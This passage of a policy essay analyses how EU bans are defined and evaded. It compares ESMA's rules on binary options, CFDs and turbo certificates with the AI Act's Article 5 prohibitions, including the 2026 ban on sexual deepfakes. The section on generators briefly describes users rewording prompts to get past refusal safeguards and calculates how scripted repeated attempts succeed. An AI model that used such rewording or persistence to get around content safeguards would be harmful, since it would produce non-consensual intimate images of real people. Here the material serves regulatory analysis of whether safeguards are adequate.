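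These are all rules in Kaplow's sense, so small differences can decide whether a product is banned. An 89-day product can be banned when an otherwise identical 90-day one is allowed. A contract that pays 180 euros plus one cent for every point the index gains falls outside the definition because its payout isn't fixed, though the buyer would hardly notice the difference. Turbo certificates, which are listed products that resemble a leveraged bet with a knock-out price, also fall outside.

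ESMA covered some of these gaps with a standard, the clause against deliberate circumvention, which also applies to people who act as a substitute for the provider. A firm that added the one cent to escape the ban would breach it, while a firm with an honest commercial reason for an unusual payout would not. This combination seems sensible because most firms can rely on the rule, and the vaguer clause mainly worries those that set out to avoid it. However, the regulator has to prove intent, which is difficult when a careful firm doesn't write its intentions down.

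### Manipulation by purpose or effect

The manipulation ban in Article 5 of the AI Act is close to a pure standard. As quoted by Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, it covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously changing how people behave. The Act also requires that the technique lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that it cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

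Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", a company that never meant to mislead anyone can still break the law if its system does so. The condition of significant harm narrows the ban, which might otherwise cover much of advertising.

The word "purposefully" fits poorly with this. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that it implies software has intentions, and so directs enforcement towards what the system "intended" when regulators should look at what it produced and who configured it. They also concede that the Act does not require the provider or deployer to have intended significant harm. Their criticism is fair as drafting advice, and a defence lawyer could certainly exploit the word. It is less clear that regulators would look for a machine's motives, since they can ask what its makers trained it to do.

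A ban by effect covers only the kind of effect it describes, and neither test example fits the description. The message reader reports on people without changing what they decide, unless the employer uses it to pick the moment when a tired employee will agree to worse terms. The weak generator seriously harms the woman in the photo, but it does not trick her into a decision.

The European Commission tried to reduce the uncertainty with examples in its guidelines of February 2025. It described personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative" and said a system probably stays within lawful persuasion if it works openly, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws. The guidelines also cover the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people, and one example there is advertising predatory financial products to residents of poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.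 So an AI system that advertises a lawful financial product can break Article 5, depending on whom it targets. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so a company that follows them has a good argument but could still be found in breach.

### Emotions at work and in education

The emotion ban defines the product by its purpose and setting. It covers AI systems sold or used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. No one has to prove harm, so companies can predict what this ban covers far better than they can with the manipulation ban.

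The guidelines distinguish between staff and customers even within a single call centre. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a pilot or driver who is getting tired.

The message reader falls outside the ban for a less obvious reason. The ban does not mention biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour such as a face, voice or gait. But the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Lasser-Chere and colleagues read the ban as covering the systems in that definition, and the Commission's guidelines take the same view. On that reading, software that finds anger in the words an employee types is lawful under Article 5. If it also analyses typing rhythm, which is biometric, the ban applies.

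The ban's biometric condition leaves out tools that infer a worker's mood from text, which is strange because the employee gets the same flag on the same manager's screen either way. This gap has become stranger as language models have improved, because text is now probably the easiest place to look for someone's mood, and offices produce a lot of it. The condition does keep the ban from covering ordinary things like a tool that suggests a friendlier tone for an email. But lawmakers could have achieved that by defining the ban by purpose, for instance by forbidding employers to use AI to assess individual workers' emotions from any data.

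The same researchers have a deeper objection to the word "infer". The Act's preamble includes serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition, yet the ban's wording implies that software can detect an inner state. They argue that the software instead sorts patterns of pixels and sound into categories that a culture has made up. A seller might therefore try to avoid the ban by claiming that its product infers nothing and merely classifies voices. The researchers' proposed replacement, "biometric pattern classification", would cover that product, but it would also cover a fingerprint lock, so on its own it is far too broad for a ban.

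The weak image generator is plainly outside, since it has no interest in anyone's mood.

### Scraping faces

The face-scraping ban is the part of Article 5 that most resembles ESMA's list of features. It forbids AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by "untargeted scraping" of face pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. Each phrase narrows the ban. Searching the web for pictures of one missing person is targeted, so the ban doesn't cover it. Buying photographs from a company that already holds them arguably isn't scraping.

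The most important limit is the type of database. According to the Inside Privacy summary, the 2025 guidelines leave out collections that are not used to recognise people, including face images for training or testing AI models where the developer does not identify the people shown. Article 5 therefore does not stop the company behind the weak generator from scraping millions of faces from the web to teach its model what faces look like. The message reader contains no faces, so this ban does not apply to it.

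Data protection law still applies to that company. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued in July for public consultation by the EU's data protection board (EDPB), set out what a private developer must do when it scrapes personal data for training. A developer that relies on its legitimate interests, as developers often do, must show that the interest is lawful, that it needs the data, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest. It should also define what it collects and filter out what it does not need. These requirements restrict the company, whereas Article 5 would have imposed a ban.

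Whether a collection of scraped face images is a training dataset or a recognition database depends on what its owner does with it, and that can change. A folder of ten million training faces becomes a recognition database once someone computes a numerical template for each face and stores it with the web address the picture came from. Even if the developer scraped the images lawfully under Article 5 and does no scraping afterwards, the ban should still apply, because the database now exists and its images came from untargeted scraping. But a company could argue that the wording covers only systems that both scrape the images and build the database. Binary options never raised this question, because a contract cannot turn into a different product after the sale.

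### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The ban on non-consensual intimate images is the most carefully built of the Article 5 definitions, and it uses several of the four methods at once. Köver (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that small, dubious "nudifier" apps had caused scandals for years, but that Grok, the chatbot built into X, drew the most attention. Early in 2026 its users made a great many sexualised deepfakes, including some of children. Lawmakers therefore had a reason not to rely on a product's stated purpose, since a ban limited to products sold for undressing people would have missed the case that caused the most anger.

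The 2025 guidelines already told providers not to market systems, including general-purpose ones, that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, and called for built-in safeguards. Guidelines are not binding, but the European Union's 2026 amendments put a similar test into law for the two newest prohibitions.

#### What the image must show

The ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. The preamble lists the body parts and explains that "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so the ban covers a believable nude set on the moon but not a cartoon. Consent must be explicit and must cover the particular generation or alteration, so a model who once posed nude has not thereby agreed to an AI version.

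An edit that puts a colleague in a swimsuit will often be outside the ban, because the preamble excludes partial nudity that reveals none of the listed parts. But the list includes exposed buttocks, so the answer may depend on the cut of the swimsuit. Listing body parts gives developers a rule they can train a filter on, but some humiliating pictures fall outside it.

#### Systems made for the purpose

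A provider breaks the ban if the intended purpose of its system is to generate such material. The provider of an app advertised for undressing strangers cannot use safeguards as a defence, and the regulator does not have to prove that any particular person was harmed.

A seller's obvious response is to add a line to its website limiting use to consenting adults. The preamble partly anticipates this. Where a provider intends its system for making intimate images, the safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that the user ticks on someone else's behalf can hardly do that. Preambles only guide the interpretation of EU laws, but a seller who gets past the purpose test with a disclaimer must still pass the other test.

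#### Systems that will do it anyway

A provider whose system has some other purpose breaks the ban only if the system meets two conditions. Its design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

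The weak generator looks guilty on both counts. Everyone in the industry knows what some users will ask for, so the outcome is foreseeable. Rewording a request is not a technical modification. How reproducible the outcome must be is harder to say. Suppose the generator refuses almost always but lets through one attempt in 200. The chance that a user gets at least one prohibited image in *n* attempts is

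1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*,

which is about 63% after 200 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. Someone with a simple script can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon. A one-off freak result presumably doesn't count as reproducible, and a user who succeeds nearly every afternoon presumably does, but the law sets no rate.

The preamble is more helpful on safeguards, which are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. As the state of the art improves, the duty gets stricter without new legislation. Matching the practice of a careless industry isn't enough, because the safeguards must also work.

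It is uncertain how the best-known companies would fare. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, and that users can get around the blocks. If rewording a prompt is enough to do that, the fault lies in the safeguards. A strict regulator could find that several famous products fit the example of the weak generator. A lenient one could answer that the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones, citing the words "sufficiently reduce".

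#### People who use the system

A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material. This includes tricking a well-protected generator into making it. An advertising agency that makes beach posters with the weak generator does not breach the ban, even if the generator's provider does. A deployer whose system produces a prohibited image by accident does not breach it either.

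Separate tests for providers and users make sense because the provider can fix the safeguards and the user knows what the picture is for. Under a single test, the law would have had to either punish innocent users of a badly made tool or excuse the company that made it.

The message reader is again untouched, as it makes no images.

#### Edits that expose nothing more

Altering an existing image does not count if the edit neither exposes more of any intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. The preamble's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and raising the brightness. Without this exception, a photo editor that sharpened a couple's own private pictures could have needed proof of consent.

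Read literally, though, the carve-out leaves a gap for the oldest kind of deepfake pornography, which replaces the performer's face in an existing pornographic video with someone else's. The edit exposes no more of the body than the original did and leaves the sexual activity unchanged, so on the bare words it is not "manipulation". Given what the law is for, a court would very likely accept that it is generation instead, because the result is a new depiction of a different identifiable person. The preamble describes the exempt cases as "mere enhancement" of an existing image, and including those two words in the article itself would have removed most of the doubt without relying on a court.

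#### Open models and gateway pages

The capability test is hardest to apply to open models, which anyone can download, run at home and alter. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned against making the developers of these models liable for every conceivable misuse by strangers. The group fears that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The new rules partly address this objection by treating anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, as the maker of a new system and responsible for it.

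Responsibility then depends on what counts as a "significant" modification. If a developer's only safeguard is a separate filter, a user who switches it off by editing one line of code has hardly made a significant modification, and the developer remains exposed. If someone has to retrain the model on thousands of images, the responsibility moves to them. Many cases lie in between, such as a small add-on file that a hobbyist trains on twenty photographs and other people install with a click. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of women in the European Parliament, want regulators to enforce the ban against the misuse of such models too.

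They also want it to cover gateway sites, which the definition misses for a different reason. A gateway page puts a named person's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier app. The researchers searched for all 720 members of the Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, and gateway pages for 22. A gateway page generates nothing itself, so its owner is not the provider of an AI system, and is not a deployer either unless they use the app. Definitions based on what a system can do will miss such owners, who only put the victim, the photograph and the tool in one place.

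The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions on 2 December 2026, the day they took effect, and will accept comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Because the guidelines are not final, companies have to decide for themselves for now what "reproducible", "adequate" and "significant" mean, and a wrong guess can already lead to a fine.

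## Selling the same thing under another name

A firm relabels a banned product when it changes only the product's name, legal form or stated purpose. Relabeling can be mistaken for redesign, in which the firm removes the harmful feature, as the ban intended. It can also be mistaken for substitution, in which customers move to a different lawful product.

A firm that sold five-minute bets on the euro redesigns its product if it switches to a two-year note that always repays the full price, because the customer can no longer lose the stake or repeat the bet a hundred times a day. It relabels the product if it keeps the five-minute bet and calls it a "digital forecast". If the firm closes and its customers open CFD accounts, they have found a substitute.

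Regulators can treat a product as a relabelled version of a banned one if it gives the buyer the same payoff or function and the harm comes from the same source. A mortgage fails the first test. Like a CFD, it gives someone a large exposure for a small deposit, but people use it to buy a home, not to bet on short-term price movements. A fixed payout from an exchange with no stake in the result fails the second test. It is less dangerous than the same payout from a dealer, because the dealer gains when the customer loses.

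The test does not depend on whether the seller meant to get around a rule. That intent matters under anti-circumvention clauses, but it does not change how much money customers lose.

### Turbo certificates

A turbo certificate is a security, usually listed on an exchange, that gives leveraged exposure to a share, index or currency. The issuer finances most of the position and the buyer pays the rest. If the price reaches a set level, the knock-out threshold, the turbo expires immediately and the buyer gets almost nothing.

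Suppose an index stands at 100. The buyer of a turbo pays 5, the issuer finances the other 95, and the knock-out is at 95. A CFD customer who wants the same exposure at 20:1 leverage puts down a margin of 5. The table shows what each customer has left, ignoring fees and assuming the CFD account holds nothing else.

| What the index does | Turbo | CFD without the 2018 limits | CFD under the 2018 limits |
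|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 103 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Falls to 98 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falls steadily to 95 | 0 | 0 | 2.5, because the firm closes the position at 97.5 |
| Opens at 90 after a bad night | 0 | −5, a debt to the firm | 0 |

The two products pay the same on an ordinary day. The turbo is safer than the old kind of CFD in a crash, because the buyer can't end up in debt. But it can be worse after a brief dip. If the index touches 95 at noon and closes at 103, the turbo buyer is left with nothing, even though the bet was right.

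Both buyers also pay for the borrowed part. A turbo's issuer collects interest by gradually raising the amount the buyer in effect owes. At 5% a year on 95, the interest comes to about 0.10 over eight days, or 2% of the buyer's 5. Over a year in which the index didn't move, it would use up almost all of the 5.

Sellers of turbos object to the comparison. FESE (2021), the federation of European stock exchanges, granted that the payoffs are nearly identical above the level at which the buyer loses everything, but argued that the products differ in their investors, trading models and legal requirements. ESMA had accepted a version of this argument in July 2018, when it left turbos out of its CFD limits. FinanceFeeds' *ESMA's restrictions on CFD offering not to affect turbo certificates* reports that it did so partly because turbos are transferable securities and typically trade on regulated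 venues with extra transparency rules. ESMA also promised to watch for firms using turbos to get around the limits.

Buyers' losses suggest that the legal differences did little to protect them. BaFin, the German financial regulator, studied about 113 million trades by 543,000 German retail clients between 2019 and 2023. ESMA's *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2025) reproduces the results. About 74% of clients lost money, and the average client lost 6,358 euros, more than 3.4 billion in total. Of those who made ten trades or fewer, 70% lost money, compared with 91% of those who made over a thousand. The average turbo had leverage of 46 when issued, more than twice the EU cap for CFDs on major indices. At that level, a fall of about 2% in the underlying asset wipes out the buyer's investment.

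The number of Germans trading turbos each year rose by about 110% between 2019 and 2023. This is consistent with CFD customers moving to turbos after the 2018 limits, and some respondents told ESMA that they had seen clients move to other leveraged products. But BaFin's data are not enough to tell how many turbo buyers used to hold CFDs, because they begin after the limits took effect and cover the pandemic years, when many people took up trading for the first time.

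The Dutch regulator, the AFM, acted first. Its *Feedback statement* (2021) reports that 68% of Dutch turbo investors lost money and that the average result was a loss of 2,680 euros. For CFDs, 76% of investors lost money and the average result was a loss of 1,201 euros. The AFM gave turbos the same leverage caps as CFDs from 1 October 2021 and rejected a proposal to set the cap at 50.

Some respondents pointed out that 54% of turbo trades made money. Most investors could still have lost money overall. Someone who gains 10 euros on each of six trades and loses 20 on each of four others has made money on 60% of trades but is 20 euros down.

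BaFin chose milder rules for turbo certificates, which took effect on 16 June 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *Turbo Certificates on a Leash*. Sellers must warn clients that seven in ten lose money, may not offer bonuses, and must make each client pass a six-question multiple-choice test, which stays valid for at most six months. Clients who fail see the correct answers and may retake the test as often as they like, so it will stop few people who want to trade. Another reason to doubt the rules is that, in BaFin's own survey, about 90% of clients at two or more firms who had already learned that turbos were inappropriate for them bought some anyway.

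BaFin refused to cap leverage because it thought the knock-out made a cap redundant, and because a cap would force dealers to stop quoting prices whenever a turbo went over the limit. ESMA found the German rules justified but replied that investors often lose everything when a turbo reaches its knock-out, so the knock-out hardly protects anyone, and that nobody had reported heavy disruption in the Netherlands. The Dutch figures support ESMA's view, with an average loss of 1.7% on turbos with leverage up to 30 and 8.6% on those above 100. That gap may exist because reckless people pick the riskier turbos, but Heimer and Simsek's study of American currency traders, which had a comparison group, also found that a cap reduced losses.

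The German rules define a turbo by its features, as a debt security that uses leverage and expires immediately at a knock-out threshold. The definition therefore covers turbos that issuers sell as "mini futures", "wave XXL certificates" and "X turbos". It does not cover a leveraged certificate that cuts its exposure after a fall instead of expiring. The consumer federation vzbv's *Einschränkungen beim Vertrieb von Turbo-Zertifikaten richtig* (2025) quotes BaFin's draft as saying that firms remain free to sell other leveraged certificates to small investors without these restrictions. Britain's FCA had tried to close that kind of gap in 2019 by extending its CFD limits to options that work like CFDs.

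### Currency trades that never settle

In an ordinary spot currency trade, the parties exchange one currency for another at today's price and deliver the money within a few days. A rolling spot trade is also called spot, but the money is never delivered because the broker automatically renews the position at the end of each period. When the customer closes the position, one side pays the other the change in price, just as with a CFD.

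ESMA's *Rolling spot forex* (2018), an official answer to a question about the CFD limits, reaches the same conclusion. A currency derivative counts as a CFD if it uses the spot price, rolls over automatically and lets a party end it at will. Stock exchanges and ESMA's stakeholder advisory group objected to including it, but ESMA kept it in because of the product's characteristics. This is one of the easiest cases in finance under the two-part test, since the payoff and the leverage are both the same.

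A seller can gain more by calling its product a future. ESMA's definition of a CFD leaves out options, futures, swaps and forward rate agreements, so the limits do not apply to a leveraged bet that qualifies as a future. Many firms now offer "perpetual futures", often on Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. These have no expiry date. Instead, regular payments from traders on one side to those on the other, set by a "funding rate", keep the contract's price close to the asset's.

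In its February statement, *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026), ESMA tells firms that such contracts are likely to be CFDs whatever their commercial name. This holds even if they have a funding rate, trade on an exchange, or come with voluntary safeguards, such as a firm's promise that clients can't fall into debt. That promise does reduce harm, but a firm can withdraw it, while the CFD limits make the same protection compulsory.

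ESMA did not say that every perpetual future is a CFD. Each firm has to analyse its own contract, and one that legally qualifies as a future stays outside the limits. ESMA issued the statement almost eight years after it wrote the definition of a CFD, and the word "future" was useful to sellers only because that definition excludes futures.

### Putting the product inside a fund

A ban can define the product well and still not apply to everyone who sells it. The EU's product intervention power covers investment firms and banks but not the companies that manage investment funds. If a regulator bans the sale of a certain type of highly leveraged fund to the public, banks and brokers have to stop selling it, but the company that manages the fund can go on selling units directly, and the buyer gets the same exposure.

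The gap extends beyond fund managers' own products. Some managers are also authorised to advise clients or run individual portfolios, and ESMA pointed out that the power does not cover those services either. It had warned the EU institutions about this in January 2017, a year before the power existed. In 2020 it asked the Commission to let regulators apply bans and restrictions to fund managers directly. Its stakeholder group wanted ESMA to announce that its measures applied to everyone, but a regulator can hardly extend its own powers that way.

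ESMA described this as a risk but gave no example of a fund that had exploited it. Respondents did warn ESMA that firms were repackaging CFDs in other legal forms, and one of them mentioned turbos. National law can fill the gap in the meantime. German law, for example, allows BaFin's turbo order to also bind some businesses that the EU power does not cover.

### Event contracts on prediction markets

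An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Prediction markets such as Kalshi let users buy and sell these contracts on anything from football matches to elections. A contract that pays 1 euro if the euro is above 1.20 dollars at noon looks very much like a binary option.

The payoff is the same, but the source of harm is only partly the same. Someone with 100 euros can buy 200 such contracts at 50 cents each. Suppose the chance of winning really is one half and the exchange charges 1 cent a contract, or 2 euros in all. The average result is

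0.5 × 200 − 100 − 2 = −2 euros,

against −10 euros for the five-minute binary option that pays back 180 on a stake of 100. On a true exchange the price comes from other traders, and the exchange has no reason to want the customer to lose. That removes one of ESMA's main complaints. The appeal to gamblers remains, and so does the ease of betting again every few minutes, with a smaller loss each time. The operator may not be neutral either. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, notes that Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades that it arranges.

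European regulators have mostly treated these contracts according to what the bet is about. ESMA's *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options* (2026), published on 3 July, explains that an event contract is a financial instrument only if its question concerns something on a list in EU law. The list includes securities, currencies, interest rates, commodities and climatic variables. The contract on the euro is therefore a financial instrument, and the national bans on selling binary options to retail clients can apply to it. A contract on a football match is not, so national gambling law determines whether it can be sold.

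Britain takes a similar position. According to Katten's *Predictable ESMA clarifies application of binary options rules to event contract*, the FCA said in March 2026 that gambling law governs contracts on sport and politics, while its permanent ban on binary options covers contracts on financial and some climatic events.

ESMA also addressed designs that add a "coupon" or "reward" to soften the effect of the ban, according to the legal blog Fintech and Digital Assets. A contract that pays 1 euro for yes and 5 cents for no still has two fixed payouts. ESMA's 2018 definition covers any pair of fixed amounts, so the 5 cents should change nothing. The blog's main criticism is that ESMA left the border with gambling law unclear. Few sellers currently operate on either side of that border. In July 2026 Europe had no licensed prediction markets, as Chepkova reported in *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction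 Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar* (2026).

In the United States, classing a product as a derivative can work in the seller's favour. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are "swaps", a kind of derivative under federal law, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply to them. Putting 50 dollars on a team has much the same payoff through Kalshi as with a bookmaker, and the states regard the contracts as sports bets under a financial name. Kalshi argues that it runs a federally supervised exchange and that fifty sets of gambling rules would make a national market unworkable.

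The courts haven't settled the matter. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Kalshi against New Jersey (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). By November, according to Vladeck, three circuits had divided on the question. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, backs Kalshi, and in late October it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies.

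New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's ruling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that 39 states and the District of Columbia support the request, and the National Football League has filed a brief in favour of state authority. If Kalshi ultimately wins, a product that many states prohibit as gambling will be lawful in all of them because of its legal category, even though the bet itself has not changed.

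### Therapy chatbots as wellbeing tools

AI products are easier to relabel than financial contracts because a seller can change the description overnight without changing the software. Chatbots that people use for mental health support are the clearest case so far.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, adopted in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so whether it covers a product depends heavily on what the seller claims.

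The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that companies had responded to the law in different ways. Ash, a mental health support app, blocked users in Illinois and complained in a message to them that the law had banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor", but around that time it dropped its therapy and medical terms and began to call the product a "chatbot for self care". Other companies changed nothing and waited for the law to become clearer.

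Ash complied by withdrawing, and its complaint is about substitution. Someone who loses access to the app can type the same worries into a general-purpose assistant that was never described as therapy. Earkick's change of wording looks more like relabelling. If the chatbot still gives distressed users the same replies, its function and risk haven't changed. It would be a redesign if the chatbot stopped attempting treatment and referred people in trouble to a human. To fine a renamed app, the state would have to show that the app still offers therapy, which chat logs might prove but the website alone would not.

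EU law gives sellers a similar reason to choose their words carefully. In its first yearly review of the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission answered a member state that had asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. It said that a chatbot marketed as addressing specific mental health conditions, or as guiding users through therapeutic interventions, would probably be a medical device and face strict controls. Most of these controls do not apply to a chatbot presented as a wellbeing tool, although the Commission acknowledged that such tools still affect users' decisions about their mental health.

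The Commission mentioned Article 5's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which might catch the worst products whatever their label because they depend partly on a system's effects. Most other self-help chatbots would fit neither the prohibitions nor any high-risk category unless they also recognise emotions. The Commission decided to keep watching and gather evidence. That is defensible for a new product, but it leaves many chatbots outside both the medical device rules and the bans, and a company can avoid the device rules by changing how its web page describes the product.

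### Emotion recognition as safety software

The ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover fatigue, so a camera that warns a lorry driver whose eyes are closing is lawful. Suppose the same camera also gives each driver a daily score for irritability and sends it to a manager. The employer might label both functions "driver safety", using the lawful one as cover for the banned one. A regulator would have to examine the two outputs separately.

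This case is invented because documented ones are scarce. The European Commission reviewed summaries of 3,791 AI incidents, most of them from press coverage between January 2024 and May 2025. Some involved emotion recognition at work and appeared to fall under the existing ban. The Commission described no incident in which a seller had disguised the product. Such summaries would rarely reveal a disguise, since a journalist who writes about "driver safety software" may not know what it measures. Regulators also had little chance to look for disguised products, because by the Commission's account the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026.

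During the review, several respondents wanted the emotion ban to cover more settings, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there.

### Avoiding a law's scope, exemptions and categories

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the most systematic account of how companies might avoid the AI Act. It studies what some lawyers call "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A manoeuvre counts as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and makes economic sense for the company.

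They sort these manoeuvres by the part of the law that a company targets. The company can argue that the Act doesn't apply to its product, that an exemption covers it, or that it belongs in a category with lighter duties. The table gives examples of each, with their historical parallels. The last column covers how far each would help against a ban in Article 5.

| Target | Example under the AI Act | Parallel from another field | Use against an Article 5 ban |
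|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wrapping an AI model in simple rule-based software and calling the result ordinary software | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get crops like genetically modified ones without the regulated technique | Complete, if a court accepts the argument |
| Exemptions | Presenting commercial work as scientific research or open source | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption | Possible for research, but the open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices |
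| Categories | Selling a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler imported vehicles as passenger cars, then tore out the rear seats so that they counted as light trucks | Limited to bans that depend on the stated purpose |

The Chrysler example clearly fits the two-part test. Import taxes were lower for passenger cars and environmental rules were lighter for trucks, so the company described the same vehicle as a car for the tax and as a truck for the environmental rules. The crops are harder to judge. The irradiated seeds were the same thing under another name if the danger lay in the crop's new qualities, but if it lay in the technique of genetic modification, the producers had removed it.

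The best-known manoeuvre in their first group is the human veneer. The Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and work with some degree of autonomy. A company could put a person between the software and its result, and argue that the software only gives advice, which the person is free to ignore. Yew and colleagues point to American medical device rules, under which, some scholars argue, a company can sometimes escape regulation by having a medical professional review the software's output.

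A human reviewer may add very little. Suppose software flags 100 call-centre workers as angry from their voices, and a clerk spends five seconds on each name and confirms 98. The manager receives almost the same list that the software produced. People tend to trust advice from machines too much, so even a reviewer who tries to catch the errors may miss most of them.

As a legal argument, though, the veneer seems weak. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "recommendations" among the system's outputs, and a recommendation is something another person decides whether to follow. The argument is even weaker against the emotion ban, which forbids the inference itself, because the software has already inferred that the worker is angry before the clerk sees the name.

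A human reviewer matters more under the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone. That ban does not apply to software that supports a person's assessment if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A police force could present a profiling tool as support for officers who have such facts, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the officers had those facts before they saw the tool's score.

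Most of the cases in the taxonomy are predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, so they draw on examples involving whales, seeds and cars. They suggest that one form of avoidance, selling "general" models to schools, may already be happening. They also accept that courts may reject some of the readings their examples rely on. Their parallels show that companies exploit definitions when it is profitable, which few people doubt, but are little help in predicting how often this will happen with AI.

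Companies also have more to gain from avoiding one of the Act's bans than from avoiding its high-risk rules. The paper cites estimates that complying with the high-risk rules can cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems, and a company that tries to avoid them and fails can still comply and sell its product. A company that avoids a ban saves its entire business, so it has a stronger reason to try a doubtful argument. But if the argument fails, it risks the Act's highest fines and has no lawful version to sell.

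## Customers, users and uses that the ban leaves out

If a ban leaves out certain customers, users or purposes, sellers can lawfully offer the same product in those cases without relabelling it. ESMA's ban on binary options protected only retail clients, so a firm could still offer professional clients five-minute bets on the euro. Moving business into an exception like this breaks no rule, so a regulator that counts breaches won't detect the shift.

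A ban can make exceptions for certain customers, who buy the product, for certain users, who operate it, such as the police or the army, and for certain purposes, such as preventing accidents. To exploit these exceptions, a customer can apply for a status that the ban exempts, and a police force that may not run a search can ask another force that may to run it. A purpose is the easiest to claim, because there is usually no record of what the user intends until somebody requires it in writing.

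### Retail clients who become professionals

EU law counts banks and large companies as professional clients automatically. Individuals can ask for the same status, which makes them professional clients on request. The firm must first judge whether the client can make investment decisions and understand the risks. An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as MiFID II, adds that the client must meet at least two of these criteria:

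- an average of 10 sizeable trades a quarter on the relevant market over the past year
- a portfolio, including cash, worth more than 500,000 euros
- at least a year in a professional job in finance that requires knowledge of the transactions in question

The client applies in writing, the firm warns the client in writing about the protections they will lose, and the client confirms in a separate document that they understand.

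The trading criterion measures how often someone trades, which is a poor guide to skill. In BaFin's study of turbo certificates, clients who made over a thousand trades lost money more often than clients who made ten or fewer. Someone who steadily lost money over forty large trades in the past year meets one of the two criteria needed to qualify.

The exception stayed small for binary options, according to ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020). This is probably largely because few people who bet 100 euros at a time meet criteria such as having half a million euros in savings or a career in finance.

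ESMA's rules on CFDs exempted professional clients, who brought in most of the revenue at IG Group and CMC Markets. In the three months to February 2019, IG, one of the largest CFD firms, had about 5,200 active professional clients and 46,600 retail clients in the countries under the rules, according to its announcement *Net trading revenue was £108.0m, 12% lower than in Q2 FY19* (2019). The professionals were a tenth of these clients but brought in 65% of the revenue, or about £7,100 each for the quarter, against £425 for a retail client. At CMC, a competitor, professionals brought in 64% in the second half of its financial year, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2019* (2019). CMC's retail clients were trading at about 35% of their earlier volume, according to its *Final results for the year ended 31 March 2019* (2019).

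Not all of this is leakage. IG Group's *Preliminary results for the twelve months ended 31 May 2019* (2019) put the average tenure of its highest-value clients at 4 years and 9 months, which means many of them were heavy traders long before ESMA acted, and some surely knew what they were doing. Still, about two thirds of what these firms earned in the region came from people the limits did not protect. It is hard to tell how those people fared, because firms must publish the percentage of losing accounts only for retail clients. The nearest evidence is ASIC's finding that most Australian wholesale clients lost money on binary options.

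Firms had a reason to encourage retail clients to switch to professional status. ESMA (2019) warned in July that some were advertising that status to retail clients, and listed slogans it considered improper, such as "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro". Firms may not reward clients for switching, and in ESMA's view even a plain comparison of the leverage available to each type of client is an inducement. ESMA also reminded firms not to accept every client who meets two of the criteria, because meeting them only indicates that a client may qualify.

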